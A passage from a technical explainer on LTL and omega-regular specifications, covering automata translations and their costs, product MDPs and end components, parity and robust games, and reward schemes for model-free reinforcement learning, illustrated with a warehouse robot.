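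The deterministic automaton accepts if some node stays in the tree from some point on and is flagged infinitely often. This is a Rabin condition with one pair for each possible node, where deletion is the bad event and a flag is the good one. Piterman's improvement renames the nodes as the tree changes, which gives a parity condition directly and a smaller automaton.

Even so, the sizes are forbidding. The following upper bounds apply to an automaton that starts with n states.

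| Construction | Bound | n = 5 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset construction, finite strings only | 2ⁿ | 32 | 1,024 |
| Piterman, to deterministic parity | 2nⁿ·n! | 750,000 | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Safra, to deterministic Rabin | 12ⁿ·n²ⁿ | 2 × 10¹² | 6 × 10³⁰ |

*Buchi Determinization Made Tighter* (2014) reports that Schewe reduced the parity bound further, to the order of (n!)². Better constructions cannot remove this kind of growth. Converting a deterministic Rabin automaton with k pairs to a parity automaton multiplies the number of states by k²·k!, which is 54 for three pairs and 3,000 for five.

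### What automata can express and LTL cannot

LTL cannot express the requirement that a robot scan at every even-numbered step, an example that Liu (2016), in *A Short Note on Infinite Union/Intersection of Omega Regular Languages*, traces to Wolper's 1983 work. An automaton can express it with only three states: Even, Odd and Failed. It alternates between Even and Odd, both marked, and moves from Even to Failed if the robot does not scan.

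The obvious LTL formula, scan ∧ G(scan → XX scan), is too strict. It requires a scan at step 0 and another two steps after every scan, so a robot that makes one extra scan at step 3 would also have to scan at every later odd step.

No other formula works either. If the robot scans at every step except step i, the specification rejects the run when i is even and accepts it when i is odd. But a formula with n occurrences of X has the same truth value on all such runs where i is greater than n, roughly because F, G and U cannot be used to count steps.

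Newman and Plummer (2026) recall in *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* that LTL can express exactly the star-free sets. These are the sets that one can build from single letters with union, concatenation and complement, but without unlimited repetition. Their automata need not count in cycles, unlike the one above, which alternates between Even and Odd.

LTL cannot express every omega-regular property, but Newman and Plummer prove that it can express all the positional ones. A property is positional if any player who can win a game with that property as the goal can do so by looking only at the current position. GF dock is an example. Any omega-regular property that LTL cannot express therefore requires memory in some game. To require a scan at every second step, a designer can add a clock that makes the label "even" true at those steps and then write G(even → scan). Industrial languages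 instead extend the logic itself. Kupferman and Sickert point out that the Property Specification Language, an IEEE standard for hardware, includes regular expressions or automata alongside temporal logic.

Automata also cannot express every property. Liu shows that "the robot scans with some fixed period", where the period can be any number of steps, is not omega-regular. An automaton with n states must repeat a state during any gap of more than n steps, so it cannot distinguish that gap from some longer ones. Lengthening each gap more than the last therefore produces a run that the automaton still accepts but that has no fixed period.

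### Guessing once

Limit-deterministic Büchi automata lie between the two extremes. They can express every omega-regular specification with a plain Büchi condition, but they restrict where guesses can occur. In *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata*, Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues (2017) define them as automata whose states divide into two parts. The second part is deterministic, contains all the marked transitions, and has no exit. An accepting path therefore makes only finitely many guesses, all before it enters the second part.

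The automaton for FG lane already has this form, except that it lacks a rejecting state for runs with no available transition. For GF alarm → GF reset, the automaton stays in an initial state and then jumps to one of two parts. The first is for runs in which the alarms have stopped, and it permanently rejects if another alarm occurs. The second is for runs in which resets never stop, and it marks every reset. A run satisfies the requirement exactly when at least one of these jumps, made at a suitable time, leads to acceptance.

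The 2018 construction by Esparza and colleagues does the same for any LTL formula. Before the jump, the automaton's state is itself a formula, which states what the rest of the run must satisfy. For example, after a request without service, G(request → F served) becomes F served ∧ G(request → F served). After a "served" step, it returns to its original form. For U, the rule is

$$\textit{after}(\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi)=\textit{after}(\psi)\lor\big(\textit{after}(\varphi)\land\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi\big)$$

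where "after" denotes what remains of a formula once the automaton has read one letter. With level U dock, a step at the dock leaves "true", a level step elsewhere leaves the formula unchanged, and a tilt elsewhere leaves "false".

The jump is a guess about which "eventually" parts of the formula will keep coming true forever and which "always" parts will hold from then on. The guess makes the remaining formula simple enough for deterministic Büchi automata to check. In this construction the initial part is deterministic too, so every accepting path contains exactly one guess.

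Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, building on Vardi's earlier work, introduced limit-deterministic automata for verifying probabilistic systems, where unrestricted nondeterminism does not work and deterministic Büchi automata are too weak. According to Esparza and colleagues (2017), researchers then neglected limit-deterministic automata for years in favour of Safra's construction and Rabin automata. Reinforcement learning has helped to renew interest in them. Hahn and colleagues chose them over Rabin automata for their model-free method, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also uses them, on the grounds that Rabin automata and ordinary nondeterministic Büchi automata both cause difficulties for learners.

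### What the translations cost

Translating a formula into an automaton can produce a very large number of states, especially if the automaton must be deterministic. A nondeterministic automaton can follow one way of satisfying the formula in each run, so its states only need to record the set of parts still to be satisfied. A formula with n parts has 2ⁿ such sets. A deterministic automaton must track every alternative at once, so each state records an "and/or" combination of parts, and there can be 2 to the power 2ⁿ of those. For n = 5, the two numbers are 32 and about 4.3 billion.

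| From | To | Worst-case size |
|---|---|---|
| LTL formula of length n | Nondeterministic Büchi | 2^O(n) states |
| LTL formula of length n | Limit-deterministic Büchi | 2^(2^O(n)) states |
| LTL formula of length n | Deterministic Rabin or parity | 2^(2^O(n)) states |
| Limit-deterministic Büchi, n states | Deterministic parity | 2^O(n log n) states |

O(n) means a quantity that grows at most in proportion to n. In the worst case, the size of a limit-deterministic automaton is therefore doubly exponential in the size of the formula, just like that of a fully deterministic one. Its advantage is its simpler acceptance condition. Making it fully deterministic can still add many states. Esparza and colleagues give a family of specifications for which a limit-deterministic automaton needs 3n + 2 states and a deterministic parity automaton needs at least n!. For n = 10, that is 32 states against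 more than 3.6 million.

Recovering a readable formula from an automaton can also be hard. Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert (2022), in *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic*, give a method for deterministic automata that do not count in cycles. The resulting formula can be triply exponential in length. To their knowledge, this was the first bound with any fixed number of exponentials. A designer who expects others to review a specification therefore has reason to keep the original formula.

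Many ordinary formulas have small automata, so worst-case bounds are a poor guide to their size. In 2017, Esparza and colleagues compared their translation to parity automata with Spot's. Spot's automata were on average 1.35 times as large on formulas from a synthesis competition and 1.12 times as large on formulas from case studies. These averages exclude the formulas on which Spot exceeded the ten-minute limit. Raising the limit to ten hours did not change the results, so Spot was far from translating the difficult formulas within the original limit.

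Large specifications usually become difficult because they combine many small demands. Suppose the warehouse has 20 customers, each with separate labels, and the owner wants every customer's requests served eventually. The formula is 20 copies of G(request → F served) joined by "and". But a deterministic automaton must track exactly which customers are waiting, because a future in which the robot serves only customers 3 and 7 and then stops is acceptable only if no one else is waiting. There are 2²⁰ possible sets of waiting customers, so the automaton needs more than a million states, and a planner must consider each of them with every position of the robot. Demands of the form GF need far fewer states when combined. An automaton can check that the robot visits each of 20 stations infinitely often by waiting for each station in turn, which takes about 20 states.

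LTL with past adds operators such as O ("once", true if something has happened by now), so that G(delivered → O collected) means that the robot delivers nothing before it has collected something. These operators do not let LTL express anything new, but they can make formulas exponentially shorter. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (Lidell and Piterman, 2026) translates such formulas into limit-deterministic Büchi automata and then into deterministic parity automata, though the translation is still doubly exponential in the worst case. The method builds states only as a search reaches them. If the warehouse never accepts requests from more than five customers at once, such a search would reach at most 21,700 of the million possible sets of waiting customers.

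## How is the best policy found when the environment is known?

A planner that knows every transition probability can calculate the highest probability of satisfying the specification and a policy that achieves it. The standard algorithm runs the specification automaton alongside the environment, finds the regions where the agent can stay forever and satisfy the specification, and computes the policy most likely to reach one of them.

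As a small example, a robot starts at a fork in a building and must satisfy GF dock. The left corridor has a slippery floor. With probability 0.9 the robot comes out in a loop between the dock and an aisle, and with probability 0.1 it slides into a dead end it cannot leave. The right corridor always leads to a loop between two shelves, with no dock. In the aisle, the robot can drive on to the dock or wait.

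### The product MDP

The product MDP pairs each state s of the environment with a state q of the automaton. When the robot acts, the environment moves with its usual probabilities, and the automaton reads the label L(s) of the state that the robot is leaving:

$$P^\times\big((s,q),\,a,\,(s',\,\delta(q,L(s)))\big)=P(s,a,s').$$

A move to a pair with any other automaton state has probability 0.

The building has six states and the automaton for GF dock has two, Away and Docked, which makes twelve pairs. The robot can reach seven of them:

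| Current pair | Action | Next pair |
|---|---|---|
| Fork, Away | Left | Dock, Away (0.9) or Dead end, Away (0.1) |
| Fork, Away | Right | Shelf 1, Away |
| Dock, Away | Drive | Aisle, Docked |
| Aisle, Docked | Drive | Dock, Away |
| Aisle, Docked | Wait | Aisle, Away |
| Aisle, Away | Drive | Dock, Away |
| Aisle, Away | Wait | Aisle, Away |
| Dead end, Away | Wait | Dead end, Away |
| Shelf 1, Away | Drive | Shelf 2, Away |
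| Shelf 2, Away | Drive | Shelf 1, Away |

The task is now to visit Docked pairs infinitely often, so the planner no longer needs the formula. A policy that looks only at the current pair can do this as well as any policy can. In the real building, the robot follows such a policy by keeping the automaton's state in memory.

The drawback is that pairing environment states with automaton states can make the model much larger. A warehouse with 1,000 states and the 24-state automaton for all three of the owner's demands form up to 24,000 pairs.

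### Where runs settle

An end component is a set of states, with some allowed actions in each, where no allowed action can lead out of the set and the allowed actions can lead from any state in the set to any other. The product above has three end components that are not part of a larger one: the dock and aisle pairs, the dead end, and the two shelves. The fork belongs to none of them, because the robot can never return to it.

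Whatever policy the robot follows, the states and actions that recur forever in its run form an end component with probability 1. If the robot chooses an action infinitely often in some state, then almost surely every possible next state also recurs, so the recurring actions never lead outside the recurring states. Those states are also connected, because the run keeps passing from each of them to all the others. This argument requires a finite environment but places no limit on the policy's memory.

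A robot inside an end component can also visit all of it forever. If it picks among the allowed actions at random, it will almost surely take each of them infinitely often, as Hahn and colleagues recall in stating the theorem. This makes it easy to check whether an end component is good, meaning that the robot can satisfy the acceptance condition inside it:

- For a Büchi condition, the component must contain a marked state or transition.
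- For a Rabin condition, the planner takes each pair in turn, deletes the bad states, and looks for a remaining end component that contains a good one.
- For a parity condition, the planner looks at the largest number in the component. If it is even, the component is good. If it is odd, the planner deletes the states with that number and repeats the test on whatever end components remain.

For example, in a component whose states are numbered 0, 1, 2 and 3, a robot that keeps visiting every state fails because the largest number, 3, is odd. It may still succeed by staying in a smaller component where the largest number is 2.

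There can be exponentially many end components, but the planner only has to list the maximal ones, those not contained in any other. The union of two overlapping end components is also an end component, so maximal ones never overlap, and there are at most as many as there are states. To find them, the planner divides the product into groups of mutually reachable states, deletes every action that might leave its group and every state with no actions left, and repeats until nothing changes.

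### Why the exact probabilities do not matter yet

The steps so far have not used the number 0.9, because finding the end components and testing which are good require knowing only which transitions are possible. If the left corridor led to the dock with probability 0.2, the planner would find the same three components and mark the same one as good.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes the general algorithm similarly. The algorithm first finds all the states from which the agent can succeed with probability 1, which takes less than quadratic time and again depends only on which transitions are possible. It then maximises the probability of reaching those states.

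It does matter, however, whether a transition is impossible or just very unlikely. Suppose each circuit of the dock loop carries a one-in-a-million risk of sliding into the dead end. The loop is then no longer an end component under the actions that circle it. A robot that keeps docking will eventually slide, so the best satisfaction probability falls from 0.9 to 0. A tiny error in the model can therefore make the planner's answer badly wrong.

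### Reaching a good component

What remains is an ordinary reachability problem. Let W be the union of the good end components, and let V(x) be the best probability of reaching W from a pair x. Then V is 1 on W, 0 wherever W is unreachable, and elsewhere

$$V(x)=\max_{a}\sum_{x'}P^\times(x,a,x')\,V(x').$$

At the fork, going left has value 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.9 and going right has value 0. The best policy therefore goes left and, if the robot reaches the dock, keeps driving round the loop. The robot has to keep driving because waiting forever in the aisle would violate GF dock, even though the robot would have reached W. At each pair in W, the planner can choose an action with some chance of bringing the robot closer to a marked pair.

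The planner can solve the equations by repeated updating or as a linear program that minimises the sum of the V(x), with each V(x) at least the value of every action at x. Repeated updating can get stuck. If the planner keeps an upper bound on each V(x), starting at 1, the bounds for shelf 1 and shelf 2 stay at 1 because each keeps the other there. The bounds at the fork would then stay at 0.9 and 1 forever. The usual remedy, described by Palasamudram and colleagues, is to merge each maximal end component into a single state and keep only the actions that leave it.

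In November 2026, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that with earlier polynomial methods, the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of bits needed to write down the problem. With the new algorithm, giving a planner probabilities to more decimal places no longer has to increase the number of operations.

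### Guesses that need the future

The product above uses a deterministic automaton. A nondeterministic automaton also needs a way to choose among its possible transitions. Treating these choices as extra actions for the robot gives wrong answers for some Büchi automata.

Suppose the owner accepts a robot that either keeps returning to the dock or reaches the dead end, where staff can collect it. The formula is GF dock ∨ F deadend. A correct nondeterministic automaton can pick one of the two outcomes on its first step and then check only that one. Every run through the left corridor satisfies the formula, so the true maximum probability of satisfying it is 1. But in the product, the robot must pick an outcome before it knows where it will slide. It succeeds with probability 0.9 if it picks the dock and 0.1 if it picks the dead end.

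The error can also change the policy. If a third corridor led to the dock loop with probability 0.95 and to the shelves otherwise, its true value would be 0.95, so the left corridor would be better. But a planner using this automaton would compare 0.95 with 0.9 and choose the third corridor.

Such mistakes only ever go in one direction. A successful path through the automaton proves that the run satisfies the specification, so the product can understate the best satisfaction probability but cannot exaggerate it. Hahn, Perez and colleagues, in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, define an automaton as good for MDPs if the two are equal in every finite MDP:

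$$\sup_{\pi^\times}\Pr\nolimits_{\pi^\times}\{\text{the automaton's path is accepting}\}=\sup_{\pi}\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\{\text{the run satisfies }\varphi\}$$

Here π ranges over policies in the environment, and π× ranges over policies in the product, which also make the automaton's choices. Deterministic automata always qualify. For example, a deterministic automaton with the states Away, Docked and Stuck, where Docked and Stuck are marked, gives the correct answer of 1 for the formula above.

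The two-state automaton for FG lane also qualifies, although it has to guess when the robot has left the marked lane for the last time. The robot can delay this guess until it has settled in an end component. If it can stay in the lane forever there, it makes the guess, and no later event can make the guess wrong. If it can't, no guess would have helped. The robot doesn't need to predict individual random events after it settles, because it knows which states can recur.

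Being limit-deterministic is not quite enough. The automaton that guesses between dock and dead end on its first step is limit-deterministic, since everything after the guess is deterministic, but it has no option to wait before guessing. Hahn and colleagues accordingly say that limit-deterministic automata suit probabilistic model checking "under mild restrictions". The standard translations from LTL meet those restrictions by tracking all the possibilities until the robot is ready to jump.

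### Planning against an adversary

Suppose an opponent, instead of the slippery floor, decides where the robot comes out and wants it to fail. The opponent always chooses the dead end, so the value of the left corridor falls from 0.9 to 0. The theorem about end components no longer helps, because an opponent, unlike chance, can avoid a possible outcome forever.

With a deterministic parity automaton, the problem becomes a parity game. Each position belongs to the robot or the opponent, its owner chooses the next move, and the robot wins if the infinite sequence of positions meets the parity condition. An opponent also makes a nondeterministic automaton's choices harder. If the robot uses the two-state automaton for FG lane, the opponent can wait until the automaton commits, push the robot out of the lane once, and then leave it alone. The run satisfies FG lane, but the automaton rejects it.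 Games therefore need either deterministic automata or Henzinger and Piterman's good-for-games automata, whose choices never depend on the future, even against an opponent.

From every position in a parity game, one of the players can force a win. Neither player needs memory, so a winning strategy can be written as one move for each position. A computer can check such a strategy in polynomial time by looking for a reachable cycle whose largest number favours the other player. The strategy is therefore a short proof of who wins, which places the problem of deciding the winner in both NP and coNP. Whether a computer could also find the winner in polynomial time was an open question. From 2017, the best algorithms took quasi-polynomial time, roughly n raised to a power that grows like a logarithm. For n = 1,000, n to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ.

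A result about a wider class of games has now settled whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results by an unreleased OpenAI model as of October 7, includes quasi-polynomial algorithms for parity, mean-payoff and stochastic games. Then Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reported a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information. Kalai does not mention parity games, but they reduce to these games in polynomial time, so they can be solved in polynomial time too.

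The reduction has two steps. In a game with n positions, give each position numbered p a payoff of

$$(-n)^p$$

and let the robot try to make its long-run average payoff positive. On any cycle that visits each position at most once, the largest number outweighs the rest. If p is the largest and is even, its payoff is nᵖ, while the other positions can subtract at most (n − 1)nᵖ⁻¹, which is less. The average is therefore positive exactly when the largest number is even. The second step replaces the average with a discounted sum whose discount factor is close enough to 1, and treats the discount as a small chance that the game stops after each move. The result is a stochastic game. Similar reductions cover parity games that contain chance as well as an opponent.

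"Polynomial" here refers to the size of the game, which includes the automaton, so the new algorithm does not make long LTL formulas cheap.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

Engineers usually estimate transition probabilities from data. A robust MDP replaces each probability distribution with a set of possible ones, and the planner looks for the policy that performs best under the worst choice from each set. If the left corridor leads to the dock with probability between 0.85 and 0.95, the robot can guarantee a 0.85 probability of reaching the dock.

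Uncertainty about the loop itself is more serious. If the risk of sliding on each circuit lies between 0 and 0.001, the worst case is 0.001, and the guaranteed probability of satisfying GF dock is 0. More data may narrow the range, but the guarantee stays at 0 until the engineers can rule out every positive risk, which usually takes an argument from the building's design.

*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the exact guarantee for any parity condition when linear inequalities describe the uncertainty sets. The paper proves that the agent and the environment both have optimal policies that are deterministic and need no memory. An environment that can change its probabilities at every step can therefore do no more harm than one that fixes them at the start.

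The algorithm of Asadi and colleagues begins with a fixed policy and computes the worst performance the environment can force. It finds the end components in which the environment can make the largest number odd, then calculates the highest probability with which the environment can drive the robot into one. This calculation multiplies two unknowns, the expected number of visits to a state, x, and the distribution p that the environment chooses there. Asadi and colleagues replace the product with a single variable, the flow f = x·p. The constraint Ap ≤ b becomes Af ≤ xb, which is linear, so a linear program can solve the problem in polynomial time.

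The algorithm then improves the policy in two ways. It switches to any action whose worst-case value for the next step is higher than the present value. When no such action exists, it looks for a group of states with equal value in which the robot could satisfy the parity condition with probability 1. The second method is necessary in the building example. Under a policy that waits forever in the aisle, the aisle and the dock both have value 0, so driving to the dock doesn't raise the value. The algorithm has to consider the whole loop to find that driving round it forever has value 1.

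Another approach converts the robust MDP into a stochastic game in which the opponent picks a corner of each uncertainty set, but these sets can have very many corners. If an action has 20 possible outcomes and each probability may differ from its estimate by up to some small amount, about 40 inequalities describe a set with 184,756 corners. In experiments with a two-minute limit, the conversion timed out at a few hundred states on two benchmarks where the number of outcomes grew with the problem, whereas the new algorithm solved inventory problems with about 1,200 states. On a slippery grid with at most three outcomes per action, the conversion was about ten times faster and handled more than 10,000 states.

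Asadi and colleagues also prove that the robust problem is at least as hard as stochastic parity games, which they described in August 2026 as having no known polynomial algorithm. The November result provides one. If the input lists every corner, the converted game is small, so the robust problem also has a polynomial algorithm. If the input gives only inequalities, the game can be exponentially larger, and the conversion does not show whether a polynomial algorithm exists.

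### When the robot cannot see its state

A robot with poor sensors may not know which loop it is in. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) gives the robot an observation instead of the state, and several states can produce the same observation. In a robust POMDP, the probabilities are also uncertain. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proves that robust POMDPs and partially observable stochastic games can be converted into each other with only a linear increase in size, so complexity results for the games carry over to robust POMDPs.

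Their results distinguish four questions about a specification: whether some policy satisfies it in every possible run, whether some policy satisfies it with probability 1, whether policies can get as close to probability 1 as desired, and whether some policy satisfies it with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.95. The second and third questions can have different answers. For example, suppose the robot must eventually choose between two doors using a noisy sensor. Taking more readings can bring the probability of choosing correctly as close to 1 as desired, but no finite number of readings makes the right choice certain.

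The table gives the answers when the robot has partial observation and the environment sees everything.

| Specification | Every run | Probability 1 | Arbitrarily close to 1 | At least a chosen probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬hazard | Exponential | Exponential | Exponential | Undecidable |
| F charger | Exponential | Exponential | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| GF dock | Exponential | Exponential | Undecidable | Undecidable |
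| FG lane | Exponential | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Any omega-regular | Exponential | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

"Exponential" means that the problem can be solved, but every algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. The algorithms track the set of states that the robot might be in, and 20 states have about a million such sets. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every input. In those cases the answer also depends on how likely each possible state is, and those likelihoods can take infinitely many values as the run continues. Knowing the exact transition probabilities would not help, because the question about F charger and a chosen probability is undecidable for ordinary POMDPs too.

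If the environment also has only partial observation, it is unknown whether any algorithm can decide the probability-1 questions for F charger and GF dock. If both sides have full observation, every entry in the table is decidable, and the probability-1 question for GF dock takes quadratic time.

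## How is a specification turned into rewards for a learner?

A planner that knows which transitions are possible can find the good end components and try to reach one. A learner that only samples transitions lacks this knowledge, but it can maximise rewards. Designers therefore look for an optimality-preserving translation, which attaches rewards to the product MDP so that every policy that maximises them also maximises the satisfaction probability. The learner only has to read the labels after each step and update the automaton's state, so it doesn't need to build the product in advance.

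### One reward for each Rabin pair

Sadigh and colleagues started from a deterministic Rabin automaton and gave each pair (Bᵢ, Gᵢ) its own reward function:

$$W_i(x)=\begin{cases}w_G>0 & \text{if } x\in G_i\\ w_B<0 & \text{if } x\in B_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The designer runs the learner once for each pair and checks whether any of the resulting policies satisfies the specification with probability 1. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that at least one will if such a policy exists, the discount factor is close enough to 1, and the penalty is large enough. A large penalty should keep the robot from visiting bad states infinitely often, and a high discount factor should make it worth visiting good ones infinitely often. They left open whether suitable rewards would still lead to the policy most likely to satisfy the specification when no policy satisfies it with probability 1.

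The method worked on their 5 × 5 grid, where a robot had to visit two regions infinitely often and avoid a third. But Hahn and colleagues found two small environments in which it fails, even though some policy in each succeeds with probability 1. These examples refute the original claim and show that the answer to the open question is no.

In the first, four squares form a block. The robot starts in one corner, with bay A next to it in the same row, bay B next to it in the same column, and a hazard in the opposite corner. It can rest or go. Going moves it along its row with probability p and along its column with probability 1 − p. The robot must settle in either bay and never enter the hazard:

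$$(\mathsf{FG}\,\text{bayA}\lor\mathsf{FG}\,\text{bayB})\land\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{hazard}$$

This is easy. The robot goes once, lands in one of the bays and rests there forever.

The Rabin automaton, however, has a separate pair for each bay. Under the rewards for bay A, resting in bay B is worth no more than entering the hazard, so a robot that lands in bay B does best to leave and try again. It then enters the hazard with probability p and returns to the start with probability 1 − p. Its chance x of ending in bay A satisfies

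$$x=p+(1-p)^2x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{1}{2-p}.$$

The rewards for bay B also lead to a success probability of 1/(1 + p). If p is one half, both policies succeed only two times in three. The original proof does not handle this case because it assumes that a single pair covers every place where a successful policy might settle.

The second environment has only one pair, with no bad states, so the Rabin condition is a Büchi condition. In the version that Hahn and colleagues later used as a benchmark, one policy always takes a marked transition at every other step. With probability 0.9, the other policy takes one at every step, and otherwise it fails permanently. If each marked transition earns a reward of 1, the policies' long-run average rewards are 0.5 and 0.9, so the learner should prefer the risky policy. Moving the discount factor closer to 1 doesn't change this ranking, and there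 is no penalty to increase because there are no bad states. Here the proof assumed that the reliable policy would also succeed from states it never visits, including those where the risky policy gets stuck.

### A small chance of stopping

Hahn and colleagues avoided the first problem by using a Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs, which has no pairs to choose between. They avoided the second by making the run jump, with probability 1 − ζ at each marked transition, to a new final state, or sink, where the agent receives a reward of 1. Otherwise, the run continues as before. There are no other rewards, so a policy's expected reward is its probability of reaching the sink.

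A run that keeps taking marked transitions has probability ζⁿ of taking n of them without jumping to the sink. This probability approaches 0 as n grows, so the run reaches the sink with probability 1, however long the gaps between marked transitions. A run that never takes a marked transition never reaches the sink. In the second environment, the reliable policy therefore correctly gets value 1 and the risky one 0.9.

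The values can still be too high. A run that takes some marked transitions and then fails may jump to the sink first, in which case it counts as a success. If it would take k marked transitions before failing, the chance of this is 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k(1 − ζ). Let a be a policy's true probability of satisfying the Büchi condition, p(ζ) its probability of reaching the sink, and f the expected number of marked transitions before the robot settles into the part of the product where it will stay. Then

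$$a\;\le\;p(\zeta)\;\le\;a+(1-\zeta)f.$$

These bounds explain why a high enough ζ gives the right policy. We need to compare only policies that look at just the current state of the product, and there are finitely many of those. Let δ be the gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best, and let f_max be the largest f for any of these policies. When ζ is high enough that (1 − ζ)f_max is less than δ, an inferior policy's value exceeds its satisfaction probability by less than δ, so it stays below the best satisfaction probability. The best policy's value is at least that probability, so it is higher than any inferior policy's value.

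If the best probability of satisfying the specification is 1, any ζ strictly between 0 and 1 is correct in theory. A policy reaches the sink with probability 1 only if it has no chance of settling in states where it would fail the specification.

In other cases the designer has to guess how high ζ must be, because δ and f_max depend on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know.

To see how much ζ matters, suppose a corridor leads the robot past the dock 40 times and then into a dead end. Its true probability of satisfying GF dock is 0, but its value is 1 − ζ⁴⁰:

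| ζ | Value of the corridor | Upper bound, 40(1 − ζ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.985 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.331 | 0.4 |
| 0.9999 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

If the only alternative is the slippery corridor from the earlier example, which leads to the dock loop with probability 0.9, the learner can be expected to choose wrongly at ζ = 0.9 and correctly at ζ = 0.99. The choice changes at about ζ = 0.944. The general argument requires ζ to be above 0.9775, which is somewhat higher than this case needs.

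### Tests of the construction

Hahn and colleagues implemented the method in a tool, Mungojerrie, and applied Q-learning to 21 models with between 3 and 122 states. The models included counterexamples and versions of the grid and the traffic network from the 2014 paper. In every case, a model checker with full access to the environment confirmed the satisfaction probability the learner had found. But in 19 of the 21 models the best probability was 1, and in such models any ζ is correct in theory. The results are therefore better evidence about whether Q-learning converges than about how hard it is to choose ζ.

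One of the 19, called "deferred", shows that theory and practice can differ even then. The agent makes a single choice between two chains of states. Every transition in the first chain is marked, but it ends in a loop with no marked transitions. The second chain has no marked transitions until it reaches a loop that contains some. The second choice is better for every ζ, but the difference can be too small to detect. With 40 marked transitions and ζ = 0.5, for example, the value of a chain like the first would be less than one trillionth below 1.

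The experimenters trained the agent for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of ζ and averaged the results of five experiments. At low ζ, Q-learning assigned the two choices equal values. Mungojerrie picks at random between tied actions, so the resulting policy succeeded with probability 0.5. As ζ rose, the success probability jumped to 1. The estimated value of the first chain kept falling until it reached its true value of 0 at ζ = 0.9999.

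High values of ζ have a drawback too, because they make rewards rare. A successful run takes an average of 1/(1 − ζ) marked transitions to receive a reward, which is 10,000 at ζ = 0.9999. Even if every step were marked, fewer than one in a hundred 80-step episodes would end in a reward at that value.

### Rewards that arrive earlier

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, found a way to reward the agent sooner without changing which policy is best. They keep the sink but give a reward of 1 for every marked transition, whether or not the run jumps. Since each marked transition leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, the expected number of marked transitions is

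$$\frac{p(\zeta)}{1-\zeta}.$$

This is the old value multiplied by a constant, so it ranks all policies in the same order.

A further step removes the sink. In the version with the sink, the chance that a run gets past its first i marked transitions is ζⁱ. The designer can therefore let every run continue and give a reward of ζⁱ for the marked transition that follows i earlier ones. A run with n marked transitions earns

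$$1+\zeta+\dots+\zeta^{\,n-1}=\frac{1-\zeta^n}{1-\zeta}.$$

Hahn and colleagues call this biased discounting and sum it up as "discount whenever you have earned a reward". Unlike ordinary discounting, it does not depend on the time between rewards. Under ordinary discounting, the policy that docks at every tenth step ranked far below one with an even chance of never docking. With biased discounting and ζ = 0.99, the two earn 100 and 50, in proportion to their satisfaction probabilities.

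Biased discounting also makes the total reward vary less between runs. At ζ = 0.99, a successful policy earns an average of 100 in the version with the sink, with a standard deviation of about 99.5. Under biased discounting, every successful run earns exactly 100.

### Two discount factors

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a similar scheme with two discount factors. In a marked state, the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts everything later by γ_B. In any other state it receives nothing and discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1. As γ approaches 1, each policy's value approaches its satisfaction probability, provided that γ_B also approaches 1 but much more slowly:

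$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}=0$$

The condition keeps the discounting between marked states small compared with the reward for reaching one. For a robot that docks at every tenth step, the value v at a docking step satisfies

$$v=(1-\gamma_B)+\gamma_B\,\gamma^{9}\,v.$$

If γ_B and γ are both 0.99, v is only 0.105, so the robot that may never dock looks better, with a value of 0.5. Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, which give v = 0.991.

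In one of the two case studies, a robot had to settle in either of two kinds of safe cell and never enter an unsafe one. The formula for this task has the same form as the one on which the Rabin rewards failed. The shortest route had a 0.2 probability of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned a longer route that reaches a safe cell with probability 1. In the other study, a robot had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, and alert an adult if the baby woke up. The automaton for this task needed 47 states, and the product had 940.

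Hahn and colleagues later showed that the two-factor scheme is equivalent to biased discounting inside an ordinary discounted learner, with γ_B = ζγ. In their account, ζ makes the rewards match the specification, and γ makes Q-learning converge.

Q-learning needs γ to be below 1. Suppose the agent can wait in a state or take a marked transition that may lead to a dead end. With γ = 1, Q-learning sets the value of waiting to the highest value of any action in that state. If a few lucky attempts raise the estimate for the risky action, the estimate for waiting rises too, and later failures can't lower it. In an example with ζ = 0.5, the estimate can approach 1 although the true value is below 0.75. If the agent also receives a reward of 1 for every marked transition, the estimates grow without limit.

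A discount factor γ close enough to 1 solves this problem without changing the best policy, but the worst-case bound on γ is of little practical use. For an environment with three states, whose probabilities are fractions with numerators and denominators of at most 10, the bound requires γ to be within about 5 × 10⁻²³ of 1. In the experiments, γ = 0.99999 was enough, and lower values gave very similar results.

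### How the schemes compare

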